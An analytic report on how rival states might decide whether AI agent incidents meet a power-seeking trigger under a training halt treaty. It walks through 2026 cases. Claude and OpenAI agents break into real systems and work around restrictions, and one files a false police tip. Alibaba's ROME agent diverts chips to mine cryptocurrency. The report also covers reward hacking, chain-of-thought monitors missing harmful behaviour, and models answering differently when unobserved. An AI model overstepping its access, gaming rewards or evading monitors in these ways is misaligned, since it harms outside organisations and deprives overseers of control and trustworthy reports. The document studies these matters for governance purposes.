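# Deciding Disputed AI Power-Seeking Incidents Between Rival States Under a Training Halt Agreement

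## What a training halt agreement is and why its trigger would be disputed

In a training halt agreement, states agree to stop or limit the training of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The agreement could apply at once or only after a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. No halt agreement is in force as of December 2026. Researchers and campaigners have written a handful of drafts, which borrow from the long record of treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and there have been a few pauses by individual companies.

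One possible trigger is an AI agent that seeks power for itself. This trigger is awkward because the incidents are ambiguous and the state where one happens has reasons to call it harmless.

### Training, agents and power-seeking

A training run is a long computation that adjusts a model's numerical settings, called parameters, until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. Pre-training sets the parameters using very large amounts of data, and post-training refines the result. Using the finished model is called inference. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) the chips carry out. Models trained with more operations have tended to be more capable. The computing power used to train the top models grew about 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*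 (2025), a white paper on limiting large runs.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running code or using websites and accounts. Its principals are the people or organisations it works for. Power-seeking is when an AI system gains or keeps resources, access or freedom from control beyond what its task and its principals allow.

Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a large data job by Friday, and the agent opens a second cloud account with a password it found in a shared folder. The agent now has access that nobody gave it. But perhaps the instruction was to use whatever was available, or the password was in the folder for exactly this purpose. An explanation like these, which doesn't involve power-seeking, is called a benign reading, and it may well be true.

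In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed on a list of red lines in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes a line against any AI system taking actions to "unduly increase its power and influence". Whether an action crosses that line depends almost entirely on how "unduly" is interpreted. The World Economic Forum (2025) instead describes unacceptable behaviours as those that an AI system must not engage in whether or not a human asked for them. If the test in a dispute is what the principals allowed, the host state (the state whose developer or agency was running the agent) can answer a complaint by saying that somebody authorised the action. Under the World Economic Forum's wording, that would be no defence.

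### A cap on training compute

Drafters have taken two routes to a halt. One is to cap the computation that anyone may put into training, from the first day and regardless of incidents. A detailed draft of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

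| Size of the training run | Rule in MIRI's November 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; only techniques from an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban, including on models older than the agreement |

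The limits are deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the cap. The draft also controls chips so that compliance with the cap can be checked. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would take about two years to reach 10^24.

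*The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same regime, also argues that never training a catastrophically dangerous model costs far less than monitoring for its use afterward. Once the model exists, governments have to watch every cluster able to run it, including small ones, and not only those able to train it.

### A halt that waits for an event

The other route lets training continue until something triggers a halt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that uses compute only to select models for scrutiny. National AI safety institutes audit those models during development, and if they find an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that development pauses. A joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West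 Propose Joint Strategy*, recommends setting red lines and requiring the immediate termination of any AI system that crosses them, along with all its copies.

The closest existing text to a behavioural trigger is a clause in MIRI's compute cap. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has its own version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which its drafters offer as an illustration, warning that they are not experts in international law. If monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", Article IV would let the international agency created by the treaty pause one training run, or a whole class of them, until the agency considers it safe to go on. MIRI's November draft keeps the clause but gives the power to a technical body whose decisions the United States or China could veto.

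The clause does not define "worrisome". Its monitoring covers declared training runs between the two thresholds, so it appears to miss an agent that misbehaves in ordinary use on a model whose training finished years ago. The clause is also only a backstop, because the treaty already bans every larger run. If an agreement instead let frontier training continue until an event occurred, the halt would depend entirely on a finding that the event had happened. None of these proposals would make a general halt depend on such a finding. They would stop only a system, a model or a class of runs.

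Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in 2026 after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI could interpret the incident and act on its own authority, but rival states would have to agree on an interpretation or accept someone else's.

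### Measurement and judgement

Deciding whether a training run passed 10^24 operations means comparing two numbers. Scher and colleagues chose compute as the measure largely because it is relatively easy to define and measure, and because a numerical limit prevents disputes over a treaty's wording. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

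The compute cap is only a stand-in for what a model can do, though. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. In their review, Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for international regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, so after two years a run at the cap could produce abilities that once took nine times as much. Somebody also has to judge when to lower the cap and how far.

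Measurement does not end suspicion either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposed agreements and concluded that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips is the first task to become intractable. Satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters is 16 H100s. Still, these disputes are about whether a particular building holds particular chips, and an inspector who gets inside can usually settle them.

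The agent and its second cloud account would be harder for inspectors to judge. Logs may establish what the agent did, but inspectors would still have to decide what its principals had allowed, which depends on how one reads a loosely written instruction. They would also have to decide whether the extra access was a symptom of something dangerous or a one-off result of sloppy permissions. Competent, honest inspectors could disagree on these questions.

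Even controlled tests give weak guidance here. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly change a model's results, and that the UK AI Security Institute itself says evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A real-world incident is harder to interpret than a test because nobody designed it to answer a question.

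Even so, there are reasons to prefer a behavioural trigger to a cap on training. A cap takes full effect on the first day, and Scher and colleagues concede that theirs would forgo beneficial capabilities and hurt industry and financial markets. A trigger would do little such harm until something goes wrong. It could also catch dangers that a cap on new training misses, such as an agent running on an existing model. States might also find a trigger easier to agree to. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public and policymakers may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, in which case some governments may be willing to promise only that they will stop after a serious incident.

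In a note to the treaty on the book's website, MIRI grants that some governments may prefer smaller steps that keep open the option of a later shutdown. It advises against this because it is not confident that the situation will get much clearer before it is too late. A disputed agent incident is a good example of this problem, because the parties have new evidence but still cannot agree on what it shows.

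A cap still requires some judgement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines agreements in which the compute limit rises once the parties meet a condition, and some proposed conditions are not numerical. MIRI's list includes a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) with years of success behind it. But training remains stopped while the parties dispute whether to lift a cap, whereas it continues if they deadlock over a behavioural trigger.

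The states' interests would widen their disagreement. A host state that accepts the charge halts one of its most valuable industries. Roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The complaining state, meaning the state that considers the trigger met, might welcome a halt that hurts its rival more than itself, even over a harmless incident.

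### Trigger findings and breach findings

A breach finding is an official conclusion that a state broke its obligations. Under MIRI's draft, a state would be found in breach if it let a company perform 10^25 operations in an undeclared data centre. The state itself would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and other states might then act to disrupt the project.

A trigger finding is an official conclusion that events have met the condition for a halt. It doesn't necessarily mean that any state broke a rule. The host state may have declared its facilities, followed every procedure and reported the incident itself, and the finding could still contradict its interpretation of events. The resulting halt may stop training by every party, including the state that complained.

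A state that raises a false alarm has to halt its own training along with everyone else, which ought to discourage frivolous complaints. But the other parties have to halt too, including those that had no incident and are training their own models, so they have a motive to accept the host state's claim that the incident was harmless. Most of them would not have this motive in a breach case, because they would have nothing to lose.

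Under Article IV of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, the agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it determined that a run violated the treaty, in which case it would have to give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. It would have no such duty if it paused a run over worrisome behaviour without finding a violation, so the other parties could receive an order with no evidence to check it against. MIRI's November draft partly closes this gap, since its technical body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China whether or not it found a violation.

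Both MIRI texts treat unauthorised development beyond the limits as aimed at superintelligence, so examiners do not need to investigate motives, but they contain no similar presumption about the intent behind an AI agent's conduct.

If an agreement requires states to report AI agent incidents and the host state hides one, that state has breached the agreement even if the incident turns out to be harmless.

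### Who wants a halt agreement and who does not

Support is broader among campaigners and scientists than among governments. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026, now weeks away. According to the Center for AI Safety, over 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that its development will be safe. Demands from inside the industry are more modest. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to back international work on the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for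 a stop or a pause.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further on 6 December 2026. He opposes a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone but would support a global, verifiable one that included China, International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reported. He called the chances of a global pause "very low", especially of keeping it in place for long, but thought it worth trying.

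The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have shown no sign of wanting a halt. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow its development. At a Washington summit later that month, Xi Jinping called for AI that stays under human control, and the two countries set up a channel for talks on AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation was unlikely anytime soon because both countries see AI as an area of economic and military competition.

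## Agent incidents that can be read in more than one way

In 2026 AI developers disclosed incidents in which their agents reached systems that nobody had meant them to access. No halt agreement was in force, so no state had to decide whether any incident met a trigger. The developers, the affected organisations and outside researchers still argued about the incidents, and some of the accounts changed within weeks.

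### Claude models that left a test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 30 July 2026 that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests the model gets a fictional scenario and a target machine from which it has to retrieve secret information. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because Claude had apparently mistaken the real targets for part of the exercise. It based this on the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works, in which Claude regularly described the internet as a simulation.

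On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that reading and conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had meanwhile rerun the models from points partway through the recorded incidents, editing the evidence to see whether the actions changed. The most worrying results came from Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software in a public repository. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still went ahead with the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to identify it as a sign of a real system.

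Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, behaved differently. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the target as a real company, but treated it as a permitted target because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional one. None of the prompts had listed which systems it was allowed to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A mistaken assumption about permission therefore explains one model's conduct in this batch of incidents fairly well, but hardly explains another's.

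A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the systems were real. In reruns, however, it usually continued. An incident log records only one of the ways the incident could have gone, so a state that judged the model by this log would have thought it safer than it was.

Mythos 5 also tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency so that it could pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address for the attack. Out of context, this sounds like an agent gathering money for itself. Anthropic found no evidence in any of the incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to evade oversight or coordinated with other agents. It summed up the misbehaviour as "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

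Anthropic was judging its own product, and it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation. Some outsiders were more lenient than the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributed the incidents to the misconfigured test and wrote that the models had believed what the environment told them. The misconfiguration did make the incidents possible, but the reruns are evidence against the claim that the models believed the environment, at least for Mythos 5.

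Anthropic first searched for incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are complete records of what a model wrote and did. That scan missed a batch, and a fourth break-in, from January 2026, came to light only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reported a milder group of cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude ran commands on other people's servers through basic software flaws, submitted forms it should have left alone, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House. It withheld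 the names of the organisations, partly at their request, which makes its account harder to check.

One of those forms was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, used it to send in a tip claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The site had marked the tip as spam, and no investigator ever received it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

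Anthropic's explanation relies on the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms in general. That is a real gap, but a person hired to try out webpages would not need a rule against inventing a witness statement in a murder case, so the wording can't fully explain what Claude did.

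Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works "around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A Korean summary of the report by Park (2026) notes that every type of case involved an attempt to finish the task. In one, Mythos 5 took an access token from a local government map site's settings file and queried the server directly. Park also reports Anthropic's view that clearer statements of the targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some failures, and that training can accidentally reward a model for getting around a restriction, a habit the model may then carry into other work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

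### The Australian Medicare service

OpenAI's incidents came to light after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company did not learn of that breach until a week after it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had earlier gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud systems. In a separate run the same day, another model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI said the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests, and it found evidence that its training may have contributed.

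OpenAI then reviewed billions of its older runs and found activity on four Australian government websites. The most serious case involved the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public tool for figures on the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had assigned a research model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble getting the figure and accessed government sites in ways nobody had authorised, as OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the incident and its handling of it, and said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

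News of the incident travelled slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the sequence from emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare service |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
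| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the service has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it, nine days after the email |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went public on 23 September, calling the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). He said the agent had found a way around blocks that had repeatedly stopped its requests.

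Two days later, Martin (2026) challenged that description in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*. Archived code showed that the site itself sent visitors to an entry point that required no login. The files the agent had supposedly written to the server might have been chart images, which the site had for years generated each time a chart was requested. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubted that this was a hack in the normal sense. At that point, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

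The archived code shows how an agent could get in without a password. It does not account for the rest of what OpenAI had told Services Australia on 10 September, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions and had created a small test file there. So the site seems to have been badly configured, and the agent seems to have gone well beyond reading it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that the same group of agents had used real attack techniques on other sites in May and June during ordinary data retrieval. That makes an innocent misunderstanding on the Medicare site less likely.

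OpenAI's own account also changed. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement, reproduced at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. For another of the four sites, a Victorian health agency, OpenAI wrote that it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's policies. OpenAI could therefore describe what its agents had done there without knowing whether they had exceeded their permission.

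### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted work twice within about two months. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI also now requires staff to pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

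The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed the discovery that a research model had gained limited internet access, as OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access.

A containment failure was reason enough for the company to stop, and it could investigate the cause afterwards. If a treaty used power-seeking as the trigger for a halt, the decision to halt would depend on the cause.

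### ROME and the diverted chips

A Chinese case looks more like resource-gathering than any of the American ones. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by researchers linked to the technology company Alibaba, describes what happened while they were training an agent called ROME. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic leaving their servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. When the alerts kept coming, they matched the times against the training records and concluded that the agent was responsible. Without being prompted to, it had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the team's chips to mining cryptocurrency. The researchers called the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning.

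Mining cryptocurrency would not obviously help an agent with an assigned task, so persistence explains ROME's behavior less well than it explains the Claude cases. But human intruders commonly use stolen computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and the public account comes only from the developers. A rival state might suspect either that the agent was more dangerous than the developers admitted or that they had blamed it for an ordinary theft.

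### Six readings and what each predicts

Most of the explanations for these incidents fall under six readings. Each implies something that an examiner could in principle look for.

| Reading | What it claims | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Human instruction | Somebody told the agent to do it | An order from before the act, and a person or group who gains from it |
| Loose task wording | The instructions left room for the act | The agent respects every limit the instructions do state, and tighter wording ends the behaviour |
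| Software fault | A faulty system let the agent in or misdirected it | A simple script sending the same requests would get the same result |
| Gaming of a training reward | Training taught the agent that shortcuts pay | The same shortcuts appear in unrelated tasks wherever they raise the score, and different training changes how often |
| Test artefact | The agent took a real system for an exercise | Clear signs that the system is real end the behaviour |
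| Power-seeking | The agent gains or keeps power beyond what its task and principals allow | The agent holds on to access or resources after the task is done, hides them or resists being stopped |

Several readings of an incident can be true at once. In the Medicare case, a faulty website, a model trained to be persistent, and an agent acting without permission all fit the evidence. Each party can then choose the true reading that suits it, and a host state could defend a benign one without lying.

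Power-seeking, as defined here, is about what an agent gained and whether anyone allowed it, while reward gaming is about why the agent acted that way. An agent that breaks into a server because its training rewarded finished tasks has still gained access that nobody gave it. Reward gaming can therefore be a cause of power-seeking, and it does not by itself make an incident harmless. If the principals' wording was loose, however, they may have allowed the act, at least on a fair reading of what they wrote.

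Drafters therefore have to choose how much a trigger should cover. If it covers any unauthorised gain, the Claude break-ins and the Medicare case would probably qualify, making several triggers in one summer. If it covers only agents that gather power for ends of their own, Anthropic's assessment would rule out all four Claude break-ins. The narrower version is hard to apply because agents that want power for themselves behave like agents that are only pursuing a task for most of an incident, taking the credential and getting around the block. Their behaviour differs once the task is finished, when an agent that cared only about the task would have no further use for what it had taken, but by then somebody has usually stopped the run.

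Concealment and resistance would be stronger signs of power-seeking, but their absence proves less as models improve. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's chain of thought for sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. These results don't show a plan to deceive, but they mean that an agent's own account of its motives is poor evidence, whichever reading it supports.

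Experiments can help decide between some readings. Editing the evidence shown to Mythos 5 tested whether its behaviour was a test artefact, and the results gave that explanation little support. Adding clues about authorisation for Opus 4.7 tested whether loose wording explained its behaviour, and the results supported that explanation much better. Experiments can also test the effect of training. Anthropic found that adding environments meant to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning, though it identified no single root cause. In a simulated version of a Claude incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world.

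Human instruction barely features in the 2026 disclosures, but it would matter a great deal in a dispute between rival states. A complaining state might suspect that the host state's intelligence agency ordered the break-in and blamed the agent. In that case, the agent was doing what its principals wanted and was not seeking power. The host state could therefore avoid a trigger finding by admitting that its own people ordered an attack on a foreign system, but few governments would admit this.

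### How existing law classes these events

Laws in California, the European Union and China already require reports of some AI or computer incidents. Under all three, the company decides, at least at first, whether an event fits the definition.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | August 2025 for the largest general-purpose models | November 2025 |
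| What counts | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | A "serious incident", such as one leading to death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property | A network incident above a set grade, by the scale of the damage |
| Who reports | The model's developer | The model's provider | The operator of the affected network |
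| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office | Cyberspace, sector or police authorities |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days by type of harm | Usually within 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

Harm is the main test in all of these rules. Nobody died or was injured in the Claude, Medicare or ROME incidents, so none of them clearly meets California's loss-of-control definition. The EU definition also covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which might catch an agent that took personal records. The only material OpenAI reported taken in the Medicare case was aggregate statistics, internal files and credentials. The Chinese rules cover software faults as well as attacks, whatever the motive, but a brief diversion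 of a company's own chips would probably fall below the grade that requires reporting.

One category in SB 53 comes closer to a behavioural trigger. It covers a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, where this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The category excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit such deception. That makes sense for companies that run these tests, but it also gives a developer a reason to describe an awkward incident as a test. The exception would not obviously cover the Claude break-ins, because those tests were meant to measure hacking skill.

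None of these laws gives another country a say in how a company classifies an incident. Australia, where the Medicare breach was the first incident of its kind, had no dedicated AI safety law. Its government found out because OpenAI chose to write to it, and ministers now plan legislation for 2027. Before states could dispute a finding, a halt agreement would have to give them the right to be told about incidents and a way to challenge the developer's classification.

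### An invented case: the nine-hour copy

The following invented case extends the earlier example of an agent that finds a password in a shared folder. Later sections return to this case.

A developer in the host state runs an agent on a frontier model that finished training months ago. An engineer gives the agent a large data-processing job, writes that the job must finish sooner than planned, and adds that the agent can use whatever is available. In a shared folder, the agent finds a credential for another team's account with a cloud company in a third country. It uses the credential to rent 64 H100 chips and starts a second copy of its job on them. After nine hours, a billing alert reaches the engineer, who stops both copies. The job is unfinished, and nobody outside the company has been harmed. Two weeks later, the complaining state learns of the incident by means it does not want to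 reveal and declares that the incident meets the trigger.

The host state has a decent answer. The engineer wrote "whatever is available", the credential belonged to the company, and splitting a job between machines is a routine way to speed it up. It could blame whoever left the credential in the folder. The complaining state would reply that the agent took a credential meant for other people, left the developer's network and set up a copy of its work where its supervisors were not looking. It would add that an ordinary program does not search folders for credentials.

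An engineer at the company might privately suspect a third explanation, that training had rewarded the model for speed and the model had learned to grab capacity wherever it could. This would weaken both governments' positions, because the agent would have overstepped but probably had no ambition beyond getting the job done.

A cap on training compute would not settle this case. Nine hours on 64 H100s comes to roughly 2 × 10^21 operations, about a fifth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's November draft, and the agent was processing data, not training a model.

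It would help most to know whether the second copy would have shut down and given up the rented chips once the job was done. The engineer was right to stop it, but that ended the only chance to find out directly. Reruns could give an estimate, but the developer holds the model, and the agent might behave differently if it recognised a rerun as a test.

If the engineer had written that the agent must stay on the company's machines, the host state could no longer use the instruction's wording as a defence. If the job had finished after six hours and the second copy had kept renting chips for the remaining three, the case for power-seeking would be much stronger, although a badly written shutdown step could still explain the extra rentals.

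## The evidence examiners would need and who holds it

In the case of the nine-hour copy, the developer holds nearly all the evidence that could show which reading is right: the logs, the engineer's message, the model and its training records. The cloud company in the third country holds a little more, and the complaining state has whatever first made it suspicious. Outside examiners would depend on all three, and at least two have a reason to be selective about what they share.

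*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows methods from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It sorts causes into system factors (training, standing instructions and the software around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent came across) and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. It also lists the records investigators would need to test for each. Public incident databases rarely have these records because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. After researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw that let a hidden instruction in an email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak confidential data, the public notices described what happened but left out the details that would explain why the assistant complied.

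*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent and gives its main goal as preventing future incidents. Most companies share that goal, but in a dispute over a halt, at least one party may prefer that the cause stay unclear.

### Activity logs

An agent's activity log records all of its inputs and outputs, including prompts, web pages, commands and replies. Ezell and colleagues want separate records for the model and for the scaffolding, the code that passes messages between the model and its tools. With both, an examiner could tell whether the model requested extra chips or a faulty script rented them. Logs may also show that an agent deleted files, disguised a process or kept using its access after the task ended. They would include a human order only if somebody typed it into the agent.

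The developer usually has the only complete log. The outside systems that the agent touched have logs that the developer cannot edit, but these record only the requests that reached them.

Logs are most easily lost through routine deletion. In 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers contracts under which they normally stored nothing. Services Australia heard about the Medicare incident 83 days after it happened. OpenAI still had its records, but a 30-day rule would have left nothing to examine. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set a default storage period, extend it when an investigation looks necessary, and keep records of riskier uses for longer. A halt agreement would probably have to make this a duty and let a complaint from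 another state suspend deletion.

Full logs contain personal data and customers' prompts, and when an agent works on its developer's own code, they also record the developer's research. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller ones. But if the host state did the redacting, it could black out damaging lines as well as private ones.

### Instructions and permissions

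To establish what the principals allowed, examiners need the user's request, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the agent) and the access rights of each account the agent used. Ezell and colleagues also propose that developers record whether the agent got into each tool with the user's credentials, the developer's credentials, or an account it had created itself. Some of this evidence never appears in a log. For example, snapshots of an agent's browser may not show that the user agreed to a data policy in an earlier session.

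This evidence exposes few secrets, unless the agent was working for an army or an intelligence agency. It is also the easiest to fake. Forging a month of consistent logs takes skill, but anyone can backdate a memo saying that staff may use one another's cloud accounts. A manager might even sincerely say that everyone knew it was allowed. Examiners would need proof of when each instruction existed, ideally from a copy outside the developer's control.

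Sometimes one party sets a model's permissions and another trains it. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to those conditions in response, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, and Anthropic said there was no evidence of an escape from a secure environment. The conditions explain how the agents could reach real people, but AISI had set those conditions and still called the actions unsanctioned. If the UK and the United States, where both developers are based, had been rivals, examiners would have needed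 AISI's records from one and the developers' records from the other.

### Re-runs of the agent

Re-runs can undermine an interpretation that the logs seemed to support, as Anthropic's did with Mythos 5. A faithful re-run needs the same model version, scaffolding, tools and settings, including the random seed (the starting number that fixes the model's random choices). Only the developer has all of these. A dishonest host state could train the behaviour out of the model before handing it over, and examiners who saw only the model's answers might never know. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer had lodged a hash of the model with an outside body before the incident, examiners could check that they were testing the same model.

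An honest developer might destroy the evidence too. Chinese and Western scientists proposed terminating systems that cross a red line, and if that meant deletion, nobody could re-run the agent. An agreement could instead require the developer to seal one copy and keep it offline.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators do re-runs on the developer's premises or through a special interface, so the developer wouldn't have to hand over the model's parameters. But inspectors from a rival state who ran a frontier model on thousands of tasks would learn a lot about what it can do.

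### Written reasoning

The chain of thought is the only part of the log where a model may state its aim outright. Ezell and colleagues count it among the few records relevant to all three of their groups of causes, and they cite a case in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed its plan to cheat on a coding test before it did so. They also warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, and that developers who penalise a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide that reasoning. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models do.

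A developer can unintentionally weaken the evidence in a model's written reasoning long before any incident, through ordinary training choices. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. After an incident, the developer could still withhold the reasoning on commercial grounds, which would be a plausible excuse because a competitor could train its own model on the text.

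### The model's internals and its training

Investigators with white-box access can examine the model's parameters and internal calculations as well as its answers. In principle, this could show whether the model represented its surroundings as a test while it was acting, which would help examiners assess the test-artefact reading. But the science cannot yet support a verdict. Ezell and colleagues say that understanding of agents' cognition and of why agents fail remains limited.

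Training records are more useful today, particularly for judging whether the agent was gaming a reward. They would show what the developer rewarded, and a comparison with earlier versions could show when the habit appeared. But they may not settle the question. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even with complete access to its own records, the company could say only that several changes that looked good separately "may have played a part" together.

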